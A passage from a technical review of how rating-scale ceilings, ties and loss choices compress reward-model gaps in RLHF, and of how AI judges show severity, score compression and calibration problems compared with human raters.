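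A model can also have separate parameters for noise and bias, as in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*. Both can enter either when people read their own evidence or when they report their confidence. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the parameter values used to generate the data, so the model doesn't have to treat bias as noise. But such tests can't show that real people follow the model.

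Whether it matters that an error term absorbs several causes also depends on the purpose. Merkle used the term to cover many possible causes because he wanted to know whether the hard–easy effect would appear under any of them. But a team that subtracts the error from its ratings needs to know which causes it is removing.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat a rater's harshness as a source of error to adjust for, while Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between their experts are legitimate and that strictness can reflect expertise. Both views are reasonable, and fitting a severity model can't establish which one is right. If a rater gives lower scores because they spot factual errors that others miss, the model will estimate a high severity and raise those scores. Before adjusting for severity, a team could have an expert check some of the answers that its harshest raters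 marked down.

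## Training a reward model on bounded ratings

Developers can use a rater model to correct distorted ratings, but many train on the ratings as they are. How much a scale-end effect then affects the rewards depends on how they turn the ratings into training targets.

### Regression on ratings

Regression trains the reward model to predict the average rating, so the model reproduces any compression in that average. In the 1 to 5 example with a response error of 1 point, the mid-scale pair (2.6 and 3.4) and the pair on an easy prompt (4.0 and 4.8) both differ by 0.8 in latent quality. The model would learn a gap of 0.76 for the mid-scale pair but only 0.58 for the pair on the easy prompt.

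Neither more data nor more raters would correct this. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) notes that least squares is biased when the outcome is censored, even in very large datasets. An outcome is censored when values beyond a limit are recorded as the limit itself.

The cut-off model of response error suggests a different loss. The developer fixes the response error $s$ from repeated ratings and treats the reward $r$ as latent quality. For ratings inside the scale, the loss is still the squared error (divided by $2s^2$). For a rating of 5, it becomes

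$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - 5}{s}\right)$$

which is the negative log of the chance that the rater reports a 5. If the reward is 5.5 and the rater gives a 5, squared error pulls the reward down towards 5. The cut-off loss doesn't, because an answer worth 5.5 would often get a 5. If every rater gives an answer a 5, no finite reward fits best, so the developer also needs a small penalty on extreme rewards.

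Least squares and the cut-off model don't always give different results. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used both to analyse survey experiments in which an AI tool gave people personalized scenarios about policy risks, and the estimates differed only when the tool moved people into the top category. On one question, about 27% of people chose the maximum whether or not they had used the tool, and both methods estimated the same tiny effect. In a later experiment, the tool raised the share choosing the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven attitude questions, and the cut-off model estimated larger effects than least squares did.

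The cut-off loss depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018), which deals with ceilings in incomplete tables of ratings, warns that such models need strong assumptions about this distribution. This is a concern for preference data because a few very inconsistent raters can make the distribution far from bell-shaped.

### Ties at the ceiling

Turning ratings into pairs causes a different problem because answers near the top of the scale tie more often. If raters round to the nearest whole number, the answers at 4.8 and 4.0 both receive a 5 about 19% of the time, and they tie 32% of the time when ties at lower ratings are included. The mid-scale pair ties 24% of the time, almost never at 5. Developers who use the plain Bradley–Terry loss usually discard ties, so they lose more of their data on easy prompts.

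However, pairs whose answers get different ratings show no compression. In these pairs, the better answer gets the higher rating 77% of the time on the easy prompt, compared with 76% for the mid-scale pair. The table shows the gaps that a reward model would learn from unlimited data under several methods. The regression gaps are in points on the scale and the others are in logits, so gaps should be compared only within a row.

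| Training target | Mid-scale pair | Pair on an easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Pairs from ratings, ties discarded | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Pairs from ratings, ties as half votes | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Pairs from ratings, one tie parameter | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Direct comparisons | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Discarding ties exaggerates both gaps, but it treats the two pairs almost equally. Its main drawback is that it throws away evidence. If raters made almost no errors, answers at 4.6 and 5.0 would both get a 5 every time, and the reward model would never learn which was better.

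Half votes bring back some of the compression. They make sense when a rater has compared two answers and found no difference, but two separate ratings of 5 don't show that. The rater may clearly prefer one answer but have no higher rating to give it.

A tie model has a similar weakness. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter $\nu$ for the tendency to declare ties. If $g$ is the reward gap between answers A and B,

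$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-g}}$$

and the chance of choosing B has the same form with $g$ in place of $-g$. The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\nu = 1$ there are no ties, and with $\nu = 2$ raters declare a tie on a third of equally good pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies this model and a close relative to a method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

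The tie model assumes that the chance of a tie depends only on the gap, but at the ceiling it also depends on how good the answers are. The table's figures for this model use $\nu = 2$ for both pairs, which leaves the easy prompt's gap about 15% smaller. If $\nu$ could differ between the pairs, the gaps would be 0.91 and 0.88, close to those from direct comparisons. A developer who adds a tie model to converted ratings should therefore let $\nu$ vary with the level of the ratings.

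Tie models are more useful when raters actually compare the answers. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that a plain Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. It uses a tie model with $\nu = 5$ to keep those gaps near zero.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also show what happens if raters have no tie option and choose at random when they see no difference. A plain Bradley–Terry model then learns the gap

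$$\hat g = g + \log\frac{2\nu + (1 + \nu^2)e^{-g}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-g}}$$

With $\nu = 5$, a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.58 and a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.15. Small gaps shrink proportionally more, whereas ignoring lapses shrinks large gaps most. Comparing how much small and large gaps shrink can therefore give an analyst some idea of the cause. The researchers propose correcting the loss for this bias, but because few human datasets include ties, they tested their methods on simulated ties or ties that AI models had labeled.

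### What smaller gaps do to the assistant

In the last step of training, the developer usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

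where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. Training multiplies the odds of the better of two answers by $e^{g/\beta}$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the original model gives both answers in each pair equally often. With the gaps learned by regression, the trained assistant chooses the better answer 82% of the time on the mid-scale prompt and 76% on the easy one. With the true gap of 0.8, it would do so 83% of the time on both. The developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$ if every gap were compressed equally, but a single $\beta$ can't undo compression that affects only easy prompts.

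*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives how far such training moves a model. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately $\text{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$. On the easy prompt, the gap is 24% smaller, so the variance is 42% smaller and the assistant moves 58% as far. Real training follows the ideal formula loosely. In the paper's small experiment, the trained model's quality improved about half as much as the formula predicted for the same KL divergence.

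Smaller gaps can also slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over prompts. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. In their experiments, they used a strong reward model in place of human preferences and made a copy that kept every ranking but separated the answers less. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with this copy and with less accurate reward models. The copy, though perfectly accurate, improved the language model more slowly.

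This is close to what a ceiling does, but the compression in the example is much milder. If it affected every prompt, the theorem's minimum time would rise by only about 20%. Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that training on an inaccurate reward model can raise its scores quickly without improving the answers as much, and that long training can make the answers worse.

How much this compression matters depends on the training method. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. A reward model that compresses the rewards but preserves their order would select the same answers.

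GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) explains that GRPO therefore doesn't need rewards for different prompts to share a scale. If all the gaps between a prompt's rewards shrink by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels that effect.

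But the division also magnifies errors in the reward model. Suppose every reward has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and half the answers to each prompt are at the higher level and half at the lower. Noise then makes up 38% of the variance in rewards on the mid-scale prompt and 52% on the easy one. GRPO would scale both prompts to the same total variance, so more of what the assistant learned from the easy prompt would be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for noisy, tightly clustered rewards, and reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers.

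If every answer gets the maximum reward, there are no differences to magnify. *GRRM* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where reward models often give many candidates the top score. *CogEvol* (2026) reports a similar problem with an AI judge of educational web pages, and spreads out the scores by describing what each level of quality looks like.

Weaker training on easy prompts may do little harm if the answers are already good enough. It does more harm when a developer wants to turn good answers into excellent ones, because the ceiling of the rating scale compresses the differences between them.

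### Losses for graded comparisons

Developers have adapted the Bradley–Terry loss to graded comparisons in several ways. Let $g$ be the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other one. Common versions are:

| Loss | Formula | Typical values, from the strongest grade down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(g - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | $-w\log\sigma(g)$ | $w$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft-label | $-p\log\sigma(g) - (1 - p)\log\sigma(-g)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

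**The margin loss**, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. With the plain loss, a gap of 3 reduces the loss to 0.05. With a margin of 3, the gap has to reach 6 for the same loss. The margin loss doesn't cap the gap for "much better" pairs, but it gives them all the same margin, whether the preferred answer barely qualifies for the label or far exceeds it.

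**The scaled loss** gives a stronger preference more weight, as if more people had voted. If three raters find answer A slightly better and one finds B much better, the best-fitting gap between the answers' rewards can be zero. If all the raters find A much better, the weights don't change the best fit, because a larger gap always fits better. Ties get no weight. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where people compare videos on a continuous scale, notes that under a similar loss a rating of exactly zero is equivalent to not contributing.

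The soft-label loss, which Apple has used, treats each grade as a probability. The four grades correspond to probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, so the best-fitting reward gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This puts a new ceiling on the rewards, because the best-fitting gap is only 2.94 even when every rater chooses "much better". Anyone who treats the 95% as an allowance for rater lapses should check it against questions with known answers.

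Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss performed much better than the plain and margin versions on HelpSteer2-Preference. The model trained with it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, almost the same as the regression model, and 93.7 when training started from the regression model. This suggests that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. But RewardBench checks only the order of the rewards, so these scores don't show which loss produces the right gaps between them.

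A reward model can also have its own ceiling. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and training increases the chance that the preferred answer gets the higher rating. This tends to push preferred answers towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. Two excellent answers that both beat weak alternatives could therefore end up close together at the top, though the spread of probabilities does show how uncertain the model is.

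### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the margins, weights and probabilities by hand, without a model of how raters pick a grade. They apply the ordered logit model to comparisons, with the reward gap in place of latent quality. On a scale from −3 to +3, with A as the first answer and $g = r_A - r_B$,

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(g - \zeta_k) \qquad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

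where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for grade $k$. The negative grades have their own thresholds, which mirror the positive ones in the symmetric version of the model. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the grade that the rater gave. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together.

Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a gap of 2, a rater chooses "much better" 27% of the time and "better" 35% of the time. At a gap of 5, the rater chooses "much better" 88% of the time. As with single ratings, the top category has no upper limit, so a grade of +3 means "at least this much better". Of these losses, the ordered logit loss is therefore the best suited to a bounded scale.

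Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold the gap falls on the wrong side of. The published formula penalises a +3 pair for going above the top threshold but has no matching penalty for a −3 pair. This may be just a notation error. If the code does the same, the loss limits large gaps in only one direction.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

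Thresholds and rewards can grow together without limit. Suppose a pair of responses has a reward gap of 1, and the rater's grade covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives that grade a probability of $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5)$, or 24%. Doubling the rewards and thresholds raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap falls between the thresholds for its grade, scaling up the rewards and thresholds always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it.

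Large neural networks can fit much of their training data, although contradictions in real ratings make a perfect fit unlikely in a simple model. Without a penalty, the thresholds kept growing during training, so the team added $\lambda \sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 1$ the thresholds settled quickly, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ they settled more slowly and in steps. The penalty also fixes the scale of the rewards, because the rewards have to fit the thresholds.

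### Results on two datasets

The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The symmetric ordered logit had the best overall score in three of the six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench. Averaged over all six, it beat each older loss by about 2 to 5 points on RewardBench and 1 to 4 on RM-Bench. But the strongest older loss varied between combinations, and compared with the best one for each, the average advantage was only about 0.2 points on either benchmark. That comparison favors the older losses, since a developer wouldn't know the best one beforehand, but it shows how uneven the gains are. All the runs used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be chance.

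RM-Bench also reports results for easy, normal and hard items, but these words refer to style. On its easy items the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and on its hard items the worse answer does. Results for the ordered logit went both ways:

| Base model and training data | Hard: ordered logit | Hard: best older loss | Easy: ordered logit | Easy: best older loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
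| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 48.7% | 38.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 40.6% | 43.9% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 39.9% | 39.2% | 84.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 41.3% | 47.6% | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 29.4% | 47.4% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 35.7% | 38.6% | 84.7% | 83.7% |

The largest gain on either hard or easy items came with a large loss on the other. This looks more like a change in how much the reward models rely on style than a general improvement in judging content. All of these models still score below 50% on the hard items, which is worse than random guessing. The results don't show how the models perform on prompts that are easy in the sense of having mostly good answers.

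The team also checked whether the model predicts the strength of a preference. The main text gives 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one grade, while a table gives 29.7% and 72.5%. According to an appendix, the higher figures come from HelpSteer3 validation data and the lower ones from 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs. Exact accuracy on the HelpSteer2 training data was 60.2%, about twice as high as on the test pairs, so much of the model's accuracy in predicting grades didn't carry over to new pairs.

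To see whether the thresholds have to be part of training, the team also added them afterwards to models trained with the older losses. The best of these models predicted the exact grade for only 16.1% of the test pairs, and the models' average errors ranged from 1.7 to 2.7 grades, compared with 1.1 for joint training. HelpSteer2 comparisons cluster around zero, so always guessing zero would probably have a smaller average error than the worst of these models. The added thresholds evidently transferred badly to new pairs. Joint training looks better in this test, but the team should have included the constant guess as a baseline.

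### Comparing the size of errors

A reward model makes an error on RewardBench when it gives the worse answer a higher reward. Llama trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors with plain Bradley–Terry and 282 with the symmetric ordered logit. In these errors, the worse answer's reward exceeded the better one's by an average of 3.83 with Bradley–Terry and 0.50 with the ordered logit. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordered logit's mistakes are less severe and mostly involve ambiguous pairs.

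The models can be compared by their number of errors, which depends only on the order of the rewards, but not by their error margins, because their rewards are on different scales. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the number of errors unchanged but make the average margin ten times as large. The ordered logit has a penalty that limits the size of its rewards. The plain model has no such penalty, and some of its error margins reached 20.

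If the average gap across all pairs, whether ranked correctly or not, were 8 for the plain model and 1.05 for the ordered logit, an average error would be about 48% of the average gap in both models, and their mistakes would be equally severe. The paper doesn't report these average gaps, so it's unclear how much of the 87% reduction comes from less severe mistakes and how much from smaller units.

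A fairer test would divide each model's error margins by its own typical gap. Another option would be to use a separate set of comparisons to find, for each model, the single multiplier that makes its predicted probabilities most accurate, then compare the probabilities the models give to their wrong choices. This would show whether the ordered logit is really less confident when it is wrong.

### Shifting every grade by one level

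Afsharrad and colleagues tested how robust the ordered logit is to noisy grades. In one test, they moved a share of the training grades up or down one level with equal probability. The RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% across all noise levels. When they applied the noise to every grade, the average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise.

The team's formula keeps every grade on the scale, so a +3 that should move up stays at +3. At a nominal 100%, only half of the +3 grades change, and all of those move down. The average for pairs originally graded +3 falls to 2.5, while the average for +2 pairs remains 2. This halves the difference between the two groups, so the test has a scale-end effect built into it.

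Its results still don't show that the reward model is immune to such effects. A shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. The benchmarks test only the order of the answers, which this noise mostly leaves intact. The team also reports that predictions of clean grades hardly changed, which is better evidence, but gives no separate results for the end categories.

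The test shifts grades up or down at random, although the team describes the shifts as a model of raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. A rater who always overstates would move grades in one direction, so the test provides little evidence about severity or other lasting habits.

Replacing grades with completely random ones lowered the RewardBench average more. It fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the grades replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them, which is close to guessing.

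### Noise and the amount of data

More data can reduce the problem of random noise in comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons, $M$. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true preferences, and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, covering 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They then used the smaller models to select or favor good answers to 128 new prompts, and used the large model to measure the improvement.

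Without noise, the best improvement at each amount of data closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

which grows ever more slowly as comparisons accumulate. For the noisy version, the team drew each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels then differed from their noiseless versions. This is the error rate for a pair with a reward gap of about 0.7, so many of the comparisons must have been close.

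The same formula fitted with noisy labels, but less closely. For best-of-N selection with the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2% of the variation in improvement without noise and 95.1% with it. For the second-smallest model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. The team's theory also predicts the same form with noisy labels, but only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

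These percentages describe only the shape of the curves, and two curves can have the same shape even if one is much lower. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that noise was harmless. The team also didn't test noisy labels with its largest trained model (4 billion parameters).

This noise is the kind that the Bradley–Terry loss assumes, where the chance of an error depends only on the gap between the two answers. With enough comparisons, the loss can recover the true gaps. The noise helps reveal their size, because noiseless labels would show only which answer is better. More data can't recover the true gaps when a model is trained by regression on ratings with a ceiling, so the scaling study doesn't show that a larger dataset would remove a scale-end effect.

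### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have isolated a reward model learning a difficulty trend created by the ends of the rating scale. Arithmetically, regression should produce such a trend, but there is little direct evidence of how large it is in trained models.

*RewardVerse* (2026) compared six video reward models with human ratings and found that most had a narrower range of scores or a clear shift towards one end. But it first converted the models' different scales to a 1 to 5 range, which could affect the result, and it didn't separate the effect of the raters' scale from the effects of the training data and the loss.

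A controlled experiment could use the same approach as Aouad and colleagues, with a large reward model in place of the raters. The researchers would choose pairs of answers that differ in quality by the same amount and assign each topic a quality level. In one run, answers to cooking prompts would be near the top of the scale and answers to legal prompts near the middle. A second run would swap the levels. If a trend followed the assigned level instead of the topic, the content of the prompts couldn't have caused it.

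They would then add the same random errors to every score and create several versions of the labels. In the worked example, with errors of 1 point, the gap on easy prompts divided by the mid-scale gap should be:

| Labels and loss | Expected ratio |
|---|---|
| Ratings without ends, regression | 1.00 |
| Ratings cut off at 1 and 5, regression | 0.76 |
| Ratings cut off at 1 and 7, regression | 1.02 |
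| Ratings cut off at 1 and 5, cut-off loss with known error | 1.00 |
| Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, paired with ties discarded | 1.04 |
| Direct comparisons | 1.00 |

The most important test is to move the top of the scale from 5 to 7. The answers and the errors would stay the same, so if the trend disappeared, the end of the scale must have caused it. The researchers should measure the gaps on new prompts and repeat the training with several random seeds. A trained network may not follow the table exactly, because it has to infer from the text which answers lie near the top. With limited data, it might smooth over the difference.

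The researchers could then train an assistant with each reward model and use the large model to measure the improvement separately on easy and mid-scale prompts. This would show whether the compression matters in practice or whether steps such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation remove most of it.

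## When the rater is an AI model

Developers now get many preference labels from language models, known in this role as AI judges. An AI judge scores an answer or chooses between two, usually on the same scales that people use. AI judges cost far less than human raters. Like human raters, they can be severe or compress their scores, but some of their errors have no close human equivalent.

### What repeated calls remove

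Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 AI judges with the methods that educational testers use on human examiners. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each judge scored every essay at least three times.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

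When a judge scored the same Portuguese essay more than once, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. This random error made up 7.8% of the total variance, compared with 16.7% for differences in judges' severity and 14.3% for their disagreements about particular essays. Averaging many calls to one judge would shrink the random error towards zero but leave the other two sources of variance unchanged.

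Developers can also reduce random error by lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated ratings, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average by more than 9 points.

Errors this small produce only a small scale-end effect. Each total is the sum of five marks out of 200, and an error of 43 points would lower the average for a perfect essay by at most about 40 points. Repeated calls, like extra human raters, don't remove that effect. They also don't remove compression, because a judge can use the same narrow range on every call.

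### Sorting essays by one human score

The Portuguese scores also seem to show strong compression. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Severity alone would put them about 88 points below the human score in both groups, so it doesn't explain the 278-point difference between the groups.

Each Portuguese essay has only one human score, which determines both its group and the judges' apparent bias. Regression to the mean would therefore produce a trend even if the judges were unbiased.

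The size of that trend depends on how noisy the human scores are. Their standard deviation is about 180 points, so if they follow a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths differ by about 504 points on average. Unbiased judges would show a trend of 504 points times the share of the variance that is error. Error would have to make up 55% of the variance to explain all 278 points.

The two raters' scores for the English essays correlate at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set, which implies that error makes up 23% to 38% of the variance. If the Portuguese scores contain a similar share of error, noise would explain about 40% to 70% of the Portuguese trend. It could explain more, since the Portuguese scores come from essay-correction websites that don't document who gave them.

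Sunkavalli allows for this problem and treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds. To check for real compression, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. All 11 judges still showed compression on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no sign of it, and the trend reversed on the fourth.

As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater with the second and found a slope in the opposite direction wherever the judges showed compression, but regression to the mean would produce that slope anyway. The split is better evidence, because it shows that compression is real on some essays and that a developer can't assume it on others.

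### A human benchmark for the slope

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured compression with a regression slope. They used 258 essays by English learners, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar. Three language models scored the essays, as did two versions of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of writing text. For each one-level rise in the human label, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels.

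A slope below 1 doesn't prove compression, because noise in the human label also flattens the line. As a benchmark, Rao and Callison-Burch regressed one human rater's scores on the other's and got a slope of 0.50. Without it, a reader might attribute the AI judges' whole shortfall from 1 to compression.

However, the benchmark is too low. The judges' slopes use a label that combines both raters, which is less noisy than one rater's score. If two raters correlate at $r$, a third rater who is just as noisy would have a slope against their average of

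$$\frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

With $r = 0.50$, the benchmark is 0.67. Rao and Callison-Burch also rounded half levels up, which affected nearly half of the labels. The published agreement figures imply that this extra noise lowers the benchmark to about 0.58. The best judge's slope of 0.44 is 88% of 0.50 but only 76% of 0.58, so comparing the judges with 0.50 understates their compression, as Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge.

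A low slope can also mean that judges and raters disagree about which essays are better, since the slope depends on the correlation as well as the spread. One version of Jev had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with the raters and a slope of 0.37. If it had spread its scores as widely as the labels, its slope would have been roughly 0.48. On this rough calculation, the narrower range accounts for only a small part of the shortfall from 1.

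The judges' severity was a larger problem on these essays. Of the human labels, 36.3% were at level 4 or 5, but no judge placed more than 4.2% of its scores there. Adding one level to every score from that Jev version raised its exact agreement with the human labels from 13.4% to 50.4%.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The raters had learned to score these essays against the work of other English learners, but the instructions described level 5 as "native-like facility". Another dataset offers some support: with identically worded instructions, the judges scored chatbot replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters in one set of conversations, but at most 0.31 levels below in another. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the instructions, and a general reluctance among the judges to give top scores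 would also fit much of the data.

Using several judges helps only with errors they don't share. On the questions with ordered levels, the three language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. If every judge misses the same unstated convention, averaging their ratings won't reveal it.

### What anchor essays repair

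A developer can calibrate a judge with anchors, which are items that people have already scored. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average difference from the human scores. In Sunkavalli's tests on new Portuguese essays, 100 anchors gave these results:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 154 |
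| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 |

Subtracting each judge's severity, as estimated from ten anchors, lowered the error to 167 points, and using 30 anchors lowered it to 162. More anchors would hardly help, because removing every judge's severity exactly would still leave an error of about 160. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays and noise in the human scores.

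That remaining error is large. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180 points, so even the best calibration does only moderately better. The comparison makes the judges look a little worse than they are, because noise in the human scores limits how well anything can predict them. If a third of the variance in those scores is noise, a perfect judge would still be off by about 104 points.

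Matching the average human score is a weak test of a judge's calibration. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four methods on a judge with an artificial bias that lowered its average by about 0.7 points. With as few as 100 anchors, all four brought the judge's average to within 0.08 points of the human average. According to the paper, a method that gave every answer the average score would also have passed.

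Calibration can increase compression. The straight line that best predicts human scores pulls uncertain cases towards the average. With a correlation of 0.52, its predictions would have a standard deviation of about 94 points, compared with about 137 for the judges' original scores and 180 for the human ones. Matching the whole distribution of human scores restores the spread but increases the error. A developer who trains a reward model by regression has to choose between lower error and a wider spread, because the spread of the scores determines the gaps between rewards.

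Calibration matters most where a decision depends on an absolute score. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failed under one severe judge. Correcting for the judge's average difference from the human scores reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing human scores.

An update to the judge can undo the calibration. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points, and the four other model changes that Sunkavalli studied also shifted them. Rescoring 20 anchors would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would require about 100 anchors.

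### Choosing a scale for an AI judge

The numbers on a scale affect how both people and AI judges rate, but AI judges seem especially likely to choose round ones. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to grade its own answers to the same questions on 13 numeric scales, then converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0 to 5 scale.

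Moving or extending the range usually had modest effects. A scale from 3 to 15 lowered the average on all six benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. A scale from −5 to 5 changed the averages by between −1.8 and +0.7 points, so negative numbers did little harm there. The largest effects came from ranges with awkward upper ends. In a follow-up test, the team compared other ranges with a 0 to 100 scale:

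| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 16.0% |
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 9.6% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% |

On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That converts to 80 out of 100, even when 7.0 may have stood for "excellent". The judge's tendency to choose a round number causes this pattern, which resembles compression. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems. On open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because what counts as excellent is more open to interpretation there.

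More ordinary scales cause smaller problems. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested combinations of ten models, four scales and three levels of instruction. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared these ratings with average human ratings on a 1 to 7 scale. The judges' average bias was 0.11 points in either direction.

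The main exception was the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they took zero to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Changing only the scale could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points, but longer instructions that explained the numbers reduced the problem. A small average bias can hide compression, since scores that are too high at the bottom cancel out scores that are too low at the top.

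The studies reached different results on how fine a scale should be. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found less bias on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on the two seven-point scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six AI judges and 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. Overall, the judges agreed with the students most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale, although the best scale varied between tasks.

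The two results aren't directly comparable because the students changed scales along with the judges, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters always used 1 to 7. A developer who already has human ratings is in the same position as Vaugrante and Hagendorff, and should test several scales for the judge against those ratings.

### Avoiding the ends or crowding the top

Some AI raters avoid both ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied 597 drawings from a dementia-screening test in which older people draw a clock. Humans had scored the drawings from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate), with almost equal numbers at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans scored 5.

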